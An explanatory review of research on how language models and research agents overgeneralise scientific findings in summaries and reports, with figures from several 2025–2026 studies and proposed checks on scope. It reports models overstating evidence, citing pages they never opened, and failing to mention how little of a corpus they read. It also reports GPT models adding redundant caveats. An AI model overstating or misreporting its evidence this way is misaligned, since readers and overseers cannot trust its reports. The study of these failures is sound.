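Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three kinds of change. Suppose a study reports that, over 12 weeks, 84 staff at a Leeds call centre slept 20 minutes longer on days when they had walked at lunch. A summary could broaden this as follows:

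| Change | Rewritten finding |
| --- | --- |
| Dropping the limits on who took part | "Office workers sleep longer when they walk at lunch." |
| Turning a past result into a present-tense truth | "Walking at lunch adds 20 minutes to the sleep of staff at a Leeds call centre." |
| Turning a finding into advice | "Office workers should walk at lunch." |

Linguists call the top sentence a generic, because it describes a whole category of people without a word such as "some" or "most". All three rewrites may be true, but the study doesn't establish any of them. Call-centre staff may differ from other office workers, the effect may fade after 12 weeks, and walking may have drawbacks that the study didn't measure.

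### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers marked each text as broad if its results included at least one of the three forms.

By this measure, 20% of the medical abstracts were already broad. The table shows the percentage of broad summaries that five of the models produced from those abstracts, using three different prompts:

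| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The three models with the highest rates exceeded the abstracts' rate by 26 to 73 percentage points. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between their summaries and the abstracts. That result makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look a little better than it was, since its rate was 40%, twice that of the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 had a rate of 41%, and its difference from the abstracts was significant.

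Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 across the models, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire in the same way as telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

The researchers also had summaries of the full articles that medical experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in frequency. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, this ratio would imply 68% for the models. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it doesn't include the Claude models that did best on abstracts.

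### Is broad wording always a mistake?

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broad statement can be justified, but they used the source text as their standard and didn't judge whether the evidence supported a wider claim. They reason that a user who asks only for a summary wants the source's conclusion, not a broader one.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this standard is too strict. Abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious, and readers expect a summary to help them understand what a result means. A paper's discussion section often claims more than its abstract, so a summary that does the same may be following normal scientific practice.

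The study's figures partly support the objection. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already worded broadly, so such wording is often ordinary usage, at least outside medicine. Tense also had a large effect on the scores. In all eight sets of results that the paper breaks down by type, the number of over-generalised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. A summary could therefore keep every limit on who took part and still count as over-generalised because it changed tense.

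Some of the changes that the study counts as over-generalisation look minor. One paper reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Other changes matter more. A trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses and the time limit and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

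Some evidence also contradicts Grawitch's claim about discussion sections. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion made the weakest claim, and the abstract made a stronger one. But the ratings measure how firmly authors state a result, not how widely they apply it, and none of the eight was among the leading medical journals.

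### How readers interpret it

Broad wording affects readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees (mostly in psychology or biomedicine), ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people in the study to everyone.

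On average, generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 higher than hedged ones. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 lower. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce heart attacks" and expect readers to infer limits that many of them don't. The two language models rated generics 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did.

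These differences are small on a five-point scale, so a change of tense alone probably misleads few people badly. Putting results in the past tense may not help much, since laypeople also applied past-tense findings more widely than experts did. When Peters and colleagues asked which of four wordings best reported a finding, 64% of the people who chose one picked "this study suggests" and 6% picked the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52% of the time, which may help explain why generics are common in models' summaries.

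### Research agents in 2026

Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't reliably see the same errors, but that was an informal test on a single paper. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) ran a much larger test of newer systems on a different task, in which agents search for documents and write long reports with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, they checked whether the reports' conclusions were firmer or broader than the cited documents justified.

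Their software first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support and another searches for exceptions and contrary results. The software groups this evidence by subject, so that findings on the same point are side by side, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means a material overstatement. The table gives results for one of the four sets of questions, in per cent:

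| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 4 |
| QUEST (open) | 55 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 6 |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61 | 7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93 | 35 |

The judge is strict, and a human annotator agreed with it on 62% of the sampled claims that it scored 3 or more. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how often each one misleads.

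Claude no longer has an advantage over OpenAI's models in this test, perhaps because recent GPT models have become more cautious, sometimes too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from papers so that they would hold up under peer review. From GPT-5.5 on, the GPT models added clearly more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had, while Claude added almost none. GPT-6 Astra also withdrew 8% of the authors' claims. Checks against the full papers showed that most of these withdrawals were justified but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

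The number of unsupported qualifications the models added depended heavily on the prompt. They added none when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing. GPT-5.5 added as many when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as when asked for one that would survive review. The accuracy prompt had the opposite effect in 2025, although revising a paragraph isn't the same task as summarising one.

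### Details lost in compression

Longer inputs may lead to broader claims because a summary of many documents has less room for each. A 1,000-word summary of the 10,000 documents in the running example has a tenth of a word per document. Sample sizes and conditions are easy to cut because a sentence usually reads well without them.

The best-known tests of long summaries don't measure whether the summaries claim too much. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) gives models collections averaging 93,000 tokens and scores whether their summaries include the expected points and cite the right documents, but not how broadly they state those points.

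In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) used the same material but varied the number of documents from two to ten, at about 750 words each. With more documents, the five models left out more of the expected points. For most models, the share of wrong or useless points in the summaries changed by no more than about five percentage points. Some summaries over-generalised, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. But the researchers classified errors by hand only for summaries of two documents, so their results don't establish whether this error became more common with more documents.

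Peters and Chin-Yee's data allow a rough comparison of short and long texts. For ChatGPT-4o, the odds that a summary drew a broad conclusion were 9 times those for the source text when it summarised abstracts, and 24 times when it summarised full articles. For DeepSeek, the figures were 3 and 41. These results are consistent with longer texts leading to broader summaries, but the abstracts and articles came from different sets of papers, and the prompts also differed.

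The number of documents an agent cited was a poor predictor of overstatement. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no such relationship among reports from the same system (a correlation of 0.03). QUEST cited about ten documents per report, among the fewest of any system, and still overstated more than half its claims.

### A few documents read, a whole corpus described

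An agent can also claim too much by reading a small part of a corpus and describing all of it. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the documents an agent opens can differ from the full set by scoring each document from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it) and comparing the two averages.

In 216 runs of a public research agent across 36 questions, the average stance of the first two documents it opened (for, against or neutral) was wrong 49% of the time. Part of the problem is that two documents are a very small sample. If 60% of a collection supports a claim and 40% opposes it, two documents drawn at random will both support it only 36% of the time.

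Listing supporting documents before opposing ones in the search results, instead of after them, also shifted the average by 0.58 points, more than a quarter of the scale. On medical review questions, where two other agents opened four studies each, the shift was 0.24. Xiao and colleagues measured only the evidence the agents opened, so a careful agent could still have described that evidence as a small sample.

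Agents may not read the documents they cite. In the test by Singha Roy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets of about 600 characters, which often leave out limitations discussed later in a paper. Reading only abstracts causes a similar problem if abstracts state results as firmly as Thelwall's ratings suggest.

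To see whether reading more would help, the researchers gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of claims with a material overstatement:

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
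| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

The cited documents averaged about 117,000 tokens per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. Both models made fewer overstatements with all that text in the prompt than with search results, so a long prompt doesn't always lead to broader claims. The extra text here contained the missing qualifications, but padding a prompt with irrelevant documents could have a different effect.

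### Findings merged into one claim

Suppose one study finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults, and another finds that it has few side effects in teenagers. A summary that calls the drug safe and effective combines the two results, although neither study showed both in the same group of patients.

Singha Roy and colleagues found this pattern in several systems. One report discussed three techniques for making AI models more efficient and concluded that together they would keep very large models fast. The cited papers supported each technique in particular settings, but none had tested the combination, and each technique adds some delay. The researchers give examples of such claims but don't count them, so it isn't known how common they are or whether they become more common with more documents.

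When Belem and colleagues asked models for only the points that several documents shared, the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news articles and 4 for conversations. In a hand-checked sample of news summaries, between 59% and 67% of the errors were points that the models had wrongly presented as shared by both documents.

Conflicting studies are a harder case, and the documents in that test contained no contradictions. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) covers medical studies that may disagree, but its closed questions can only show whether a model reaches the experts' conclusion, not whether it would word that conclusion too broadly in a summary.

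### Checks on scope

A system that extracts findings from many documents can store each finding with its limits. For the call-centre study, the record would include "84 staff, one call centre in Leeds, 12 weeks". The prompt for the summary then contains those limits even if it doesn't include the paper.

Short records can contain much of the useful information in full documents. Singha Roy and colleagues had models revise their reports using the evidence that the scoring software had collected, which was a tenth to a fifth as long as the full documents. Overall quality scores rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, versus 4.1 and 9.7 with the full documents. The researchers didn't measure whether the revised reports overstated less.

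The summary should also state how many documents the system found and how many it read in full, for example "340 papers found, 12 read in full". The harness can take these numbers from its log, which is safer than relying on the model to mention gaps, since the OpenAI agents in MExAS rarely mentioned them, even after reading a tiny part of the corpus.

Software can then scan the draft for wording that may claim too much. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system for automated medical reviews, checks for 12 patterns, including advice for all cancer patients based on a study of one type of cancer and claims of long-term benefit based on 12 months of data. This kind of scan is easy to run, but it can't determine whether a broad statement is justified.

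For the most important conclusions, a second model can search the sources for both support and exceptions, as the scoring software did. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim should link to its specific evidence, which also makes the claim quicker for a person to check. Similarly, the second model should have to cite a supporting passage for any caveat it adds, or the summary may fill up with the redundant caveats that Liao and colleagues found.

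Comparing a claim with its sources can't reveal evidence that the agent never collected. *DeepFact* (2026) lists omitted counter-evidence and biased samples as collection errors, separate from claims that go beyond the evidence. To look for collection errors, a developer can run a new search for contrary results or have the model read a random sample of the documents it hasn't opened.
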